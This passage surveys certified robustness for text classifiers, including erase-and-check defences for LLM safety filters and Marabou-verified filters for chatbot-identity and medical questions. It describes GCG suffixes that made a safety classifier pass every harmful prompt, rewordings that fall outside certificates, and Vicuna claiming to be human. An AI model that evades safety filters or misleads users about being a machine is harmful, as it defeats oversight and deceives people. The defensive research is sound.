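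Their best model was a small convolutional network that scans short windows of text, averages the results and passes them through two further layers with 100 hidden units. After ordinary training, it classified 89% of reviews correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 0.1%. This is the share of test texts for which the verifier proves that the classifier is right on every permitted variant. Some of the failures were actual misclassifications. For example, replacing "found" with "discovered" in a complaint about a terrible film changed the classification to positive.

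They therefore trained the network on a mixture of its usual loss and the worst loss that the interval bounds allow. Certified accuracy rose to 74.2%, but ordinary accuracy fell to 81%. A search for harmful substitutions brought accuracy down to 75.0%, so accuracy under the worst substitutions lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the search took over three hours. An LSTM, a network that reads words in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy with the same training.

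### Limiting the number of changes

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed at most δ changes per text. A box represents this limit poorly because it lets every word change at once. For example, suppose a text has ten words, each represented by a number, 0 for the original and 1 for its synonym, and its score is 1.5 minus their sum. One substitution lowers the score to 0.5, which is still positive, but the box allows all ten numbers to reach 1 and gives a lower bound of −8.5.

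Their region is instead the smallest convex shape around the original sentence and all its single-substitution variants. In the example, the ten numbers then add up to at most 1, and the lower bound is exactly 0.5. For larger δ, they stretch the shape away from the original by a factor of δ. The stretched shape contains every permitted sentence. If two substitutions shift the original *x*<sub>0</sub> by *u* and *v*, then

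$$x_0 + u + v = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + 2u) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_0 + 2v)$$

so the doubly edited sentence is the midpoint of two corners of the stretched shape. Those corners themselves match no sentence, since each moves one word twice as far as its synonym does.

The network had a single convolutional layer with 100 filters, each five symbols wide, and classified sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film-review snippets. With at most three changes per sentence, there were few enough variants to test them all, up to 5,136 per sentence for synonyms and up to 1.4 million for keyboard typos. Testing every variant gives the exact share of sentences for which the classifier is always right.

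| Edits (up to 3) | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Typos | On attack examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Typos | To be verifiable | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Synonyms | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Synonyms | On attack examples | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Synonyms | To be verifiable | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

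The second row is a good argument for proof over testing. A classifier trained on examples from a standard typo attack was 74.9% accurate against that attack, but for most sentences some combination of typos still defeated it. For example, the attack missed "sern" for "seen". The two figures are much closer for synonyms, presumably because there are far fewer variants to miss.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues expected their bounds to loosen as networks got deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this happened with BERT, where interval bounds became too loose to give any usable result.

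### Why bounds loosen through attention

Jia and colleagues also certified a shallow network that uses one attention step to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reaching 72.4% after training it for certification. Certification becomes difficult when attention steps are stacked.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). Instead of using lists of synonyms, they let the vectors of one or two words move by up to ε in any direction and looked for the largest ε they could certify. This gives a radius for each review rather than a certified accuracy. Their classifiers had one to three layers, with hidden sizes of 256 in the attention part and 512 in the rest, and their layer normalisation left out the division by the standard deviation. The table gives average radii over ten Yelp reviews, with one word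 changing and ε measured as straight-line distance.

| Layers | Ordinary accuracy | Radius from interval bounds | Radius from Shi and colleagues | Distance to nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 91.6% | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Shi and colleagues found the distances on the right by trying every word in the vocabulary. These distances hardly change with depth, which suggests that the deeper classifiers are about as robust as the shallow one and that only the bounds deteriorate. The certified radius is 48% of the distance with one layer and 7% with three.

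The loss comes largely from the attention scores, each of which multiplies the vectors of two words. When both vectors are uncertain, the verifier has to approximate the products with planes. Huang, Wei and colleagues give the average gap between a product *xy* and the best such plane as ε<sub>x</sub>ε<sub>y</sub>, where ε<sub>x</sub> and ε<sub>y</sub> are half the widths of the ranges of *x* and *y*, so doubling both widths quadruples the gap.

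Depth makes this worse in two ways. In a 32-word review with one changed word, the first attention layer computes 32 × 32 = 1,024 scores, and only the changed word's score with itself multiplies two uncertain vectors. After that layer, every word's vector depends on the changed word, so all 1,024 scores in the second layer multiply two uncertain vectors. The ranges are also wider, because they include the slack from the first layer.

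*Fast and precise certification of transformers*, by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), reduces the slack with zonotopes. A zonotope writes each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. In the two-input classifier of the previous section, with radius 0.2, the inputs are *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 + 0.2*e*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 + 0.2*e*<sub>2</sub>. Both ReLUs stay on, so

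$$z = (1.5 + 0.2e_1 + 0.2e_2) - (0.5 + 0.2e_1 - 0.2e_2) - 0.3 = 0.7 + 0.4e_2$$

The term *e*<sub>1</sub> cancels, and the lowest score is 0.3, which is exact, whereas interval bounds gave −0.1.

Bonaert and colleagues report certified radii that are on average 28 times as large as the previous best. They also produced the first certificates for transformers on long texts in which any word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. Trying every combination in these cases would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues, the method does not verify more than the most precise version of the 2020 verifier, and its advantage is speed.

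The size of verified models has grown slowly since then. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers 1,400 verification tasks on transformers with up to six layers and a hidden size of 512, compared with 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. It allows only one word to change, and it still uses the Yelp and SST datasets and the simplified normalisation.

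*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how depth weakens certification in a synthetic four-layer transformer. Passing zonotope-like shapes through the layers one at a time certified 12.5% of queries of one type at layer 2 and none at layer 3, with a radius of only 0.005. A different construction recovered all the lost certificates by approximating the whole stack of layers with one linear function, but it estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points. Sampling can miss the largest error, so the certificates are guaranteed only if the estimate is not too low.

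### Cert-RNN and toxic comments

One early verifier, *Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021), did deal with content moderation. It certified recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and one of its four test datasets consisted of online comments from a public competition. The comments had six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Du, Ji and colleagues merged these into a single "toxic" class and drew a balanced sample of 6,720 toxic and 6,720 normal comments for training and 1,280 of each for testing. The test comments averaged 34 words.

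The simpler of their two classifiers keeps a hidden state *h* of 32 numbers and updates it at each word:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is the vector of word *t*, with 100 coordinates, and the final state determines the verdict. The network has no attention, but a 34-word comment requires 34 updates, and any slack in the bounds carries over from each update to the next. Cert-RNN represents the state as a zonotope and encloses each tanh curve between two parallel lines. The other classifier was an LSTM with 32 hidden units, whose gates multiply uncertain quantities, much as attention does.

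For each comment, Cert-RNN held all the words but one fixed and searched for the largest ε such that every coordinate of that word's vector could shift by up to ε without changing the verdict. It repeated this for each word and kept the smallest ε. Over 1,000 correctly classified comments, these values averaged 0.0332 for the simple network and 0.0117 for the LSTM, although the LSTM was more accurate (93% against 90%). An earlier verifier, POPQORN, averaged 0.0190 on the simple network. The reported running times on the simple network were 98 minutes for Cert-RNN and 35 hours for POPQORN; on the LSTM, Cert-RNN took 65 hours.

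These certificates are real proofs about a toxicity classifier, but it is doubtful that they cover any change of wording. Du and colleagues gave a random vector, with coordinates between −0.1 and 0.1, to each word that lacked a ready-made one. The chance that two such vectors differ by at most 0.033 in all 100 coordinates is below 10<sup>−51</sup>, so a region of that size around one of these words almost certainly contains none of the others.

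The radii are more useful for comparison. Du and colleagues used them to find the words a verdict is most sensitive to and to rank training methods. In a run on 500 comments, training with interval bounds raised the average radius from 0.0205 to 0.0416, with accuracy at 91%, while two methods based on attack examples raised it only to 0.0258 and 0.0238. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) later removed the one-word limit in *RNN-Guard*, which allows every word's vector to change at once and trains recurrent networks to withstand those changes.

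### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly edited copies of a text, for instance with random synonyms, and takes a majority vote. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier flags a random copy of *x*. If an attacker changes *x* to *x*′, the two texts still share many possible copies, so *p* can change by at most the non-overlapping part of their distributions. If *p*(*x*) is 0.9 and the non-overlapping part is at most 0.3, then *p*(*x*′) is at least 0.6 and the vote still flags the text. The method works for a classifier of any size because it doesn't require bounding the network. However, the certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier, and it holds only with high probability because *p* has to be estimated by sampling.

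The random edits can also reduce accuracy. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, the smoothing method SAFER links many unrelated words through chains of synonyms, the same problem that put "good" and "bad" in one group. SAFER gained some robustness only by letting its ordinary accuracy fall from 96% to 82%. The paper's own smoothing method reached a certified accuracy of 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB, again for word substitutions only.

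### Erase-and-check

People who attack a chatbot have no reason to keep their changes small or natural. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack, appends a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that one such 20-token string made their safety classifier label every harmful prompt in the test as safe.

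Their defence, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the incoming prompt, runs the safety classifier on each remainder as well as on the full prompt, and flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. Let *g*(*y*) be 1 if the classifier flags the text *y* and 0 if not, and let *D<sub>d</sub>*(*x*) contain *x* and everything that remains after deleting up to *d* tokens from it. The procedure computes

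$$\mathrm{EC}_d(x) = \max_{y \in D_d(x)} g(y)$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let *P* be a harmful prompt that the classifier flags on its own, so *g*(*P*) = 1.
2. An attacker adds at most *d* tokens to *P* and sends the result, *x*. Deleting exactly those tokens from *x* gives back *P*, so *P* is a member of *D<sub>d</sub>*(*x*).
3. The maximum over *D<sub>d</sub>*(*x*) is therefore at least *g*(*P*) = 1, and the procedure flags *x*.

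The procedure tries every possibility, so the defender doesn't need to know which tokens the attacker added. Running the classifier 21 times covers every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens. The proof uses no property of the classifier, so it holds for an 8-billion-parameter guard model as well as for a tiny one.

The number of runs depends on where the attacker can put the tokens. If they can only go at the end, the procedure deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure deletes each block of up to *d* tokens in turn. If they can be scattered, it does the same for each subset of up to *d* tokens. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the counts are as follows.

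| Added tokens | Runs of the classifier | *n* = 20, *d* = 6 | *n* = 40, *d* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | *d* + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | *nd* − *d*(*d* − 1)/2 + 1 | 106 | 611 |
| Scattered | sum of C(*n*, *k*) for *k* from 0 to *d* | 60,460 | about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> |

Long additions take many runs to check, even when the added text is a single block. A 300-token role-play preamble in a 500-token prompt would take about 105,000 runs.

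Kumar and colleagues tested two safety classifiers, Llama 2 with suitable instructions and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. The proof guarantees that a classifier detects at least as large a share of harmful prompts under attack as it does without one. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts from a public collection, and DistilBERT detected all 120 that they had set aside for testing. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the classifier misses in their plain form, and the detection rate for requests outside these two sets still has to be measured.

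Checking more remainders makes false alarms on harmless prompts more likely, since each check can raise one. Deleting the last word of "how do I kill a child process", an ordinary programming question, leaves a sentence that any safety classifier ought to flag. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 runs would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless prompts, and 611 runs about 46%.

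For DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had also trained on shortened versions of harmless prompts, the measured rates were much lower than that. When it deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens, it passed 98.3% of harmless prompts and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. When it deleted up to six scattered tokens, it passed 99.2%, but the time per prompt rose from 0.32 seconds at two deletions to 28 seconds at six. Llama 2, without such training, passed 97% when deleting from the end and lost accuracy faster when deleting blocks from the middle.

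The test set contained only 120 harmless prompts, so 98.3% means two false alarms. A test set that small can't show whether the method could meet a target such as the 0.1% refusal rate that Anthropic's researchers calibrated several of their classifiers to.

Checking only some of the remainders saves time but no longer provides a proof. With a random 30% of them, DistilBERT still caught more than 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds. Kumar and colleagues also found that the full procedure gave considerably stronger guarantees than randomised smoothing. Their method can exploit the fact that it only has to stop harmful prompts from passing as harmless, since nobody gains by making a harmless prompt look harmful.

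### Rewordings outside these sets

A synonym list probably allows "purchase" for "buy", so a certificate for "How do I buy a tiger in America?" could also cover "How do I purchase a tiger in America?" It could not cover "Which American dealers sell tigers?", because every sentence in a word-substitution set keeps the original's number of words, word order and syntax.

The set of allowed substitutions is also narrow. In the lists that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no substitute. A writer who wants to avoid the word "tiger" can also use a phrase like "big striped cat" instead of a near neighbour. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues state that their specification does not cover paraphrase attacks.

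*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021) certifies models against edits that the user defines with rules, which can go beyond substitution. According to *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), this was still the only technique that could verify arbitrary sets of edits, such as insertions, deletions and swaps, and it worked only on recurrent networks. The user also has to write each rule in advance, and no short list of rules can generate all the ways of asking for a tiger.

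Erase-and-check allows the length to change, but only by adding tokens, and the original request must remain word for word among them. If the attacker changes even one word of the request, deleting tokens cannot recover the original. The guarantee then depends on whether the safety classifier flags the altered request on its own.

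## Sentence classifiers verified in embedding space with Marabou

"Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" mean the same thing but share only the word "a", so a certificate for word swaps or added tokens cannot cover both. A good encoder gives them similar embeddings, so a single box in embedding space can enclose both. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) built regions for reworded sentences this way and checked them with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The journal version (2025) describes this as the first use of a complete SMT-based verifier on language.

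Casadio and colleagues chose two tasks in which a missed question could have legal consequences or cause harm. The first is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because new laws forbid chatbots to mislead people about this. The R-U-A-Robot dataset has 6,800 sentences, of which 2,720 call for the chatbot to identify itself, 3,400 do not, and 680 are unclear. Casadio and colleagues counted the unclear ones as robot questions because they preferred false alarms to misses. The second task is to recognise medical queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset contains 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. A filter for these questions has the same job as a safety classifier, which is to catch one kind of request however the user words it, although neither task involves harmful content as such.

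Instructing a chatbot to do this worked badly. Casadio and colleagues told Vicuna-13b, an open chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed reply to every question about its identity. Vicuna gave that reply to only 58% of those questions, and about half of the sentences that received it were about something else. Vicuna also claimed to be human in at least five cases.

### A frozen encoder and a small network

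The encoder is a compact Sentence-BERT model with 22 million parameters, which turns each sentence into 384 numbers. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduces these to 30. The network to be verified takes those 30 numbers as input and has 128 ReLUs, two outputs and about 4,200 parameters. Each output represents one class, and the higher output decides the label. After ordinary training, the network correctly labels 93.6% of the robot test sentences and 94.5% of the medical ones.

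The group had already released its pipeline as a Python library, *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023). They left the encoder out of the proof because of its size, and said the best verifier could handle at most a few hundred thousand nodes. ANTONIO generates the rewordings, embeds them, builds the boxes and trains the network. It then saves the network and the boxes in the standard file formats of the annual verification competition, so any competing verifier can read them.

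### The embedding gap

Neural network verification was developed mainly on images, where every point near a photograph is also an image, though perhaps a noisy one. The encoder maps each sentence to a point, but sentences are discrete, so most points come from no sentence, and the encoder has no inverse to turn a box back into a list of texts. A proof about a box therefore covers infinitely many vectors but possibly only one sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

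They also use the term for a different failure, in which the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. In one of their examples, Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which leaves out the question of whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's embedding lies in a box that Marabou has certified for robot questions, the network will mislabel it.

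### From cubes to semantic subspaces

The simplest region is a cube around one embedded sentence, in which each coordinate may change by at most ε. The cube extends equally far along every coordinate, whether or not rewording the sentence moves the embedding that way.

A semantic subspace is a box fitted around the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings of it. Casadio and colleagues set its limits as Jia and colleagues did for synonyms, but each point represents a whole sentence rather than a word. For example, ANTONIO makes six variants of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" by deleting a word, repeating a word, swapping neighbouring words, adding a negation, changing the tense or changing a verb from plural to singular. With the original sentence, the box encloses seven points. Other boxes come from typos, which ANTONIO makes by inserting, deleting, replacing, swapping or repeating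 a letter. For the medical queries, Casadio and colleagues also used Polyjuice, a language model fine-tuned to produce variations of whole sentences.

A box is a crude fit, because its corners can lie far from every rewording. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit much better, but the number of steps needed to compute it grows as *p*<sup>*m*/2</sup> for *p* points in *m* dimensions. For 3,400 robot questions in 30 dimensions, that is about 10<sup>53</sup> steps, whereas a box needs only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. For a single sentence, the hull would also be too thin. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull is flat in the other 24, and an unseen rewording would almost never land exactly on it. New rewordings are more likely to fall inside the box because it includes space around the points.

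Casadio and colleagues reduce the wasted space by rotating the data first. Suppose four embeddings lie at (0, 0), (1, 1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). The box around them has an area of 1, most of it empty, because the points lie along a diagonal. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, the box becomes about 1.41 long and 0.28 wide, and its area falls to 0.4. Singular value decomposition finds the right rotation in any number of dimensions. It writes the matrix of embeddings as

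$$X = U \Sigma V^{*}$$

where the columns of *V* are the directions of greatest spread. Multiplying *X* by *V* lines these directions up with the axes.

They also tried boxes around many different questions at once. A box around all the robot questions also contains sentences from the other class, so a shrinking algorithm removes these one by one. For each sentence, it moves one side of the box just far enough to exclude it, choosing the side that loses the fewest robot questions. However, rewordings of the excluded sentence may still be inside, and if the network labels one of them correctly, no proof for the box can exist. Another approach sorts the questions into 50 to 250 clusters and draws a box around each.

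### Verifiability and generalisability

Let *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>l</sub>* be the regions, *c<sub>i</sub>* the class that region *i* should have, and *N* the network. Let *v*(*N*, *S<sub>i</sub>*, *c<sub>i</sub>*) be 1 if the verifier proves that *N* assigns every point of *S<sub>i</sub>* to *c<sub>i</sub>*, and 0 otherwise. Verifiability is the share of regions with a proof:

$$W = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} v(N, S_i, c_i)$$

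This figure alone says nothing about whether the regions contain any sentences, so Casadio and colleagues introduced a second measure. Given a set *T* of embedded rewordings, generalisability is the share of them that fall inside at least one region:

$$G = \frac{|T \cap (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_l)|}{|T|}$$

To obtain *T*, they applied each kind of edit four times, at random places, to their training sentences. This produced 144,500 reworded robot questions and 11,209 reworded medical queries. The following figures come from ERAN, an incomplete verifier that passes linear bounds through the network.

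| Regions | Robot: verifiability | Robot: generalisability | Medical: verifiability | Medical: generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| One shrunken box around the class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

ERAN certifies nearly all the small cubes around medical queries, but these cubes contain only 10 of the 11,209 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Cubes ten times as wide contain 3,194 of the rewordings, but most of the proofs fail. Clustering does not help much, since ERAN certifies at most 1.3% of the clustered boxes for robot questions and 4.1% for medical queries.

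The paper's single box around the robot questions is less than five times as wide per coordinate as a cube with ε = 0.05 or more, but in 30 dimensions that gives it 10<sup>19</sup> times the volume. A modest increase in width is thus enough to make a provable region practically impossible to verify.

### Better shapes

Semantic subspaces do better on both measures than cubes of similar size. The proofs in the next table come from Marabou, which certifies more regions than ERAN.

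| Regions | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot, boxes from word edits | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, boxes from Polyjuice | 61.57% | 28.74% |

On the robot questions, the boxes have about the same average volume as the cubes, so the gain comes from their shape. Marabou certifies far more of the Polyjuice boxes than of the cubes, even though the Polyjuice boxes have 200 times the volume. Together, the boxes from word edits fill less than 10<sup>−22</sup> percent of the space that the training sentences span, yet they contain nearly half of the test rewordings. Casadio and colleagues find this encouraging, and it shows that rewordings move embeddings in predictable directions.

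The 47.67% generalisability figure is the share of rewordings that fall inside any box, whether or not Marabou certified it, and Marabou certified fewer than one in eight of these boxes. If the certified boxes contained rewordings at the average rate, certificates would cover about 6% of the rewordings. The test is also lenient, because the rewordings come from the same editing rules that shaped the boxes and are edits of sentences that already have their own boxes. It therefore doesn't measure how often a user's independently worded question would fall inside a box.

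### Adversarial training inside the boxes

To make more boxes provable, Casadio and colleagues trained the network on the worst points they could find inside them. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for an input that the network handles badly. Starting from a point in the box *S*, it repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss *L*, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

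$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_S\big[\,x_t + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\,\big]$$

Here *y* is the correct label, and proj<sub>*S*</sub> moves the point back into the box if it falls outside. In the usual version, *S* is a cube and the step size γ is a single number. A semantic subspace can be much wider in one direction than in another, so here γ has a separate value for each coordinate. Training then adjusts the network to label the resulting point correctly.

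For comparison, they also trained networks on the reworded sentences (data augmentation) and with PGD inside cubes of radius 0.05. The table gives the share of boxes that Marabou certified. In each row, the rewordings used for training are the same kind as those used to shape the boxes.

| Boxes | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | PGD in cubes | PGD in semantic subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
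| Robot, word edits | 11.69% | 11.30% | 41.93% | 45.12% |
| Robot, typos | 4.88% | 8.49% | 21.99% | 30.41% |
| Medical, typos | 64.03% | 37.05% | 79.32% | 77.59% |
| Medical, Polyjuice | 61.57% | 38.22% | 66.22% | 82.24% |

Data augmentation sharply lowered verifiability on the medical queries but made little difference on the robot questions, possibly because it corrects the network at isolated points, while a proof also depends on the space between them. PGD raised verifiability in every row and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point on these tests.

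Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the semantic subspaces plays the key role, but their figures only partly support this. In the first three rows, PGD inside plain cubes already brings most of the gain, and on medical typos it does slightly better than PGD inside the matching boxes. Semantic training has a clear advantage only in the Polyjuice row, where it leads by 16 points. That order reverses with ERAN as the verifier, which certifies 59.76% of the boxes for the cube-trained network and 57.36% for the semantically trained one.

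Training does not change generalisability as measured here, which depends only on the boxes. It also does not compensate for regions that are too large. After PGD training, ERAN still certified at most 6% of any set of clustered boxes.

### Four verifiers on the same network

The choice of verifier matters about as much as the training. Casadio and colleagues trained a network on the Polyjuice boxes, then ran four verifiers on the same boxes.

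| Verifier | Shape | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.10% |

ERAN and CORA are incomplete verifiers, and their bounds were too loose to verify many boxes that do have the property. Replacing the boxes with zonotopes, which can lie at an angle to the axes, nearly doubled CORA's result. The two complete verifiers do not support zonotopes as input regions.

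The paper's survey of earlier research says that Marabou achieves higher verifiability than α,β-CROWN, but this table shows the opposite. Given unlimited time, two complete verifiers should agree on every box. The six-point gap therefore suggests that Marabou left at least about 60 of the 989 boxes undecided, presumably because it ran out of time, even though the network has only 128 ReLUs.

### Harder rewordings and larger encoders

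In further experiments, Casadio and colleagues combined typos, word edits and Vicuna's paraphrases, for up to 16 rewordings per sentence. They also tried two larger GPT-based encoders, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Before building the boxes, they discarded rewordings whose embeddings were too far from the original's. They then used Marabou to check the boxes for two networks, one with ordinary training and one trained with PGD inside the boxes.

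| Task and encoder | Training | Boxes certified | Rewordings inside certified boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 22 million | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot, 22 million | PGD | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Robot, 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 0.35% | 0.42% |
| Robot, 2.7 billion | PGD | 11.63% | 13.52% |
| Medical, 22 million | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical, 22 million | PGD | 73.47% | 70.60% |
| Medical, 2.7 billion | Ordinary | 13.44% | 16.03% |
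| Medical, 2.7 billion | PGD | 24.92% | 25.48% |

The last column counts only certified boxes, so it is more relevant to a user of the certificates, but it still doesn't test new wordings. The robot figures are shares of 44,013 rewordings, exactly the number that Casadio and colleagues generated before discarding any, so the test sentences are apparently the ones that shaped the boxes. Each box necessarily contains the rewordings that shaped it, which would explain why the two columns are almost equal.

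The robot questions are harder to certify than the medical queries partly because the network gets many rewordings wrong. With ordinary training and the smallest encoder, it recognised 91% of the robot questions in the test set but only 72% of their rewordings. If the network mislabels one sentence in a box, no verifier can certify that box. PGD training raised the figure for rewordings to 94%.

This improvement came with more false alarms. On the robot test set, precision (the share of flagged sentences that really are robot questions) fell from 95.7% to 85.1%. Since the two classes are equally large, the network went from flagging about 4% of the other sentences to flagging about 17%. With the largest encoder, precision fell to 63%, so the network flagged well over half of the other sentences. The classifier therefore gained some of the additional certificates by flagging more of everything.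 The effect was much smaller on the medical queries, where precision with the smallest encoder fell by two percentage points.

Marabou certified far fewer boxes from the larger encoders than from the small one on both tasks. According to *NLP verification*, the larger encoders' boxes have between 10<sup>52</sup> and 10<sup>55</sup> times the volume, or roughly 60 times the width in each of the 30 coordinates, though part of this difference may only reflect the scale of each encoder's output.

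### Embedding error

A certified box can contain sentences that do not belong there, such as Vicuna's question about enjoying a conversation. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues take a set *U* of embedded sentences from the other class and count the regions that contain at least one of them:

$$F = \frac{1}{l} \sum_{i=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[\,U \cap S_i \neq \emptyset\,]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if region *i* contains an intruder and 0 if not. They call *F* the embedding error. For *U*, they used either 40,270 rewordings of sentences that are not robot questions or 12,709 rewordings of sentences that are not medical queries.

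The highest embedding error was 0.09%, or 3 boxes out of 3,400, for the PGD-trained network with the smallest encoder on the robot questions. Of the 40,270 unrelated rewordings, 101 landed in certified boxes. These included "You a liar" and "You a chump", which are word edits of questions with the same form as "Are you a robot?" The embedding error was zero throughout on the medical queries. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but does not appear severe, and note that one could remove the few affected boxes.

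The 0.09% figure understates the problem. Two networks gave different counts on the same boxes, so the search for intruders apparently covered only certified boxes, but the count was divided by all 3,400. Marabou had certified about 744 of them, and 3 out of 744 is 0.4%, which is still low. A more serious limitation is that *U* contains only rewordings of sentences from the other class. Vicuna produced its question about enjoying a conversation by rewording a robot question, so the measure would not count it as an intruder even though it has lost its original meaning. Worse, if Vicuna's paraphrases help to shape the box, this sentence is inside from the start unless an earlier check removes it.

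### Checking the paraphrases

How often rewordings lose their meaning is therefore a separate question, which Casadio and colleagues examined in three ways. In the most direct, two people rated 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences. They judged the original label to be wrong for 20% and 24% of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions, compared with 1% and 5% of robot questions altered by typos and word edits. For Vicuna's medical paraphrases, the figures were 4% and 0%, although one rater was unsure about another 26%.

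The samples are small, with 50 Vicuna paraphrases per task, and the raters often disagreed about which sentences had changed class. Their agreement on labels was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Casadio and colleagues classify as below satisfactory. Still, if one paraphrase in five is wrong and the errors are independent, a box built from four paraphrases has a 59% chance of containing at least one wrong one. Errors probably cluster on difficult sentences, which would lower that figure, but it could hardly fall close to 0.09%.

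Checking every paraphrase by hand would take too long, so they also tested automatic methods. One is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the embeddings *a* and *b* of two sentences:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Casadio and colleagues kept only rewordings with a similarity above 0.6 to the original. The boxes in the table of encoders use this filter. With the smallest encoder, the filter removed 33% of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions. On these questions, the share of boxes that Marabou certified for the PGD-trained network rose from 15.92% without the filter to 21.89% with it. Generalisability also rose, from 19.00% to 21.65%, even though the boxes were smaller.

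The filter is useful for verification, but passing it is weak evidence that a sentence has kept its meaning. It removed 12% of the robot questions with a typo, though typos rarely change a question's meaning, and less than 1% of those with a word edit. The result also depends on the encoder, since the largest one would have kept 82% of the Vicuna paraphrases instead of 67%. The filter uses the same encoder as the classifier, so if that encoder places two unrelated sentences close together, the filter will pass them for the same reason that the box encloses them.

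The third check, ROUGE-N, counts the words or sequences of *N* words that two sentences share. After filtering, Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions shared 57% of their single words with the original but only 21% of their three-word sequences, so they didn't just copy long stretches of text. A good paraphrase may share few words with its original, and high overlap does not guarantee the same meaning. Casadio and colleagues looked through the paraphrases and found errors that such scores can't detect. Vicuna took "Where did my period go??" literally and wrote about having misplaced it, and it turned "Hair loss!" into mock-Shakespearean exclamations.

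### What the proofs cover

Each certificate is an exact statement about a network with 128 ReLUs and a box in 30 dimensions. It applies to any sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, but how many sentences do, and whether they all deserve the same label, is estimated from samples. These samples come from the same generators as the boxes, so the estimates are weak evidence about users who choose their own words, and weaker still about users trying to evade the filter.

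Casadio and colleagues accept that the gap will never close completely. They expect no perfect encoder, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two sentences mean the same thing, but they argue that researchers can still measure the gap and reduce it. Earlier papers on verified language classifiers reported verifiability but not how many unseen sentences the regions contained, so a set of tiny cubes could look like a success. They want every such paper to report generalisability, embedding error and the volume of its regions as well. They also show that better shapes, PGD training and filtering each improve the results. Because the pipeline is modular, a better encoder or paraphrase generator can replace the current one without changes to the rest.

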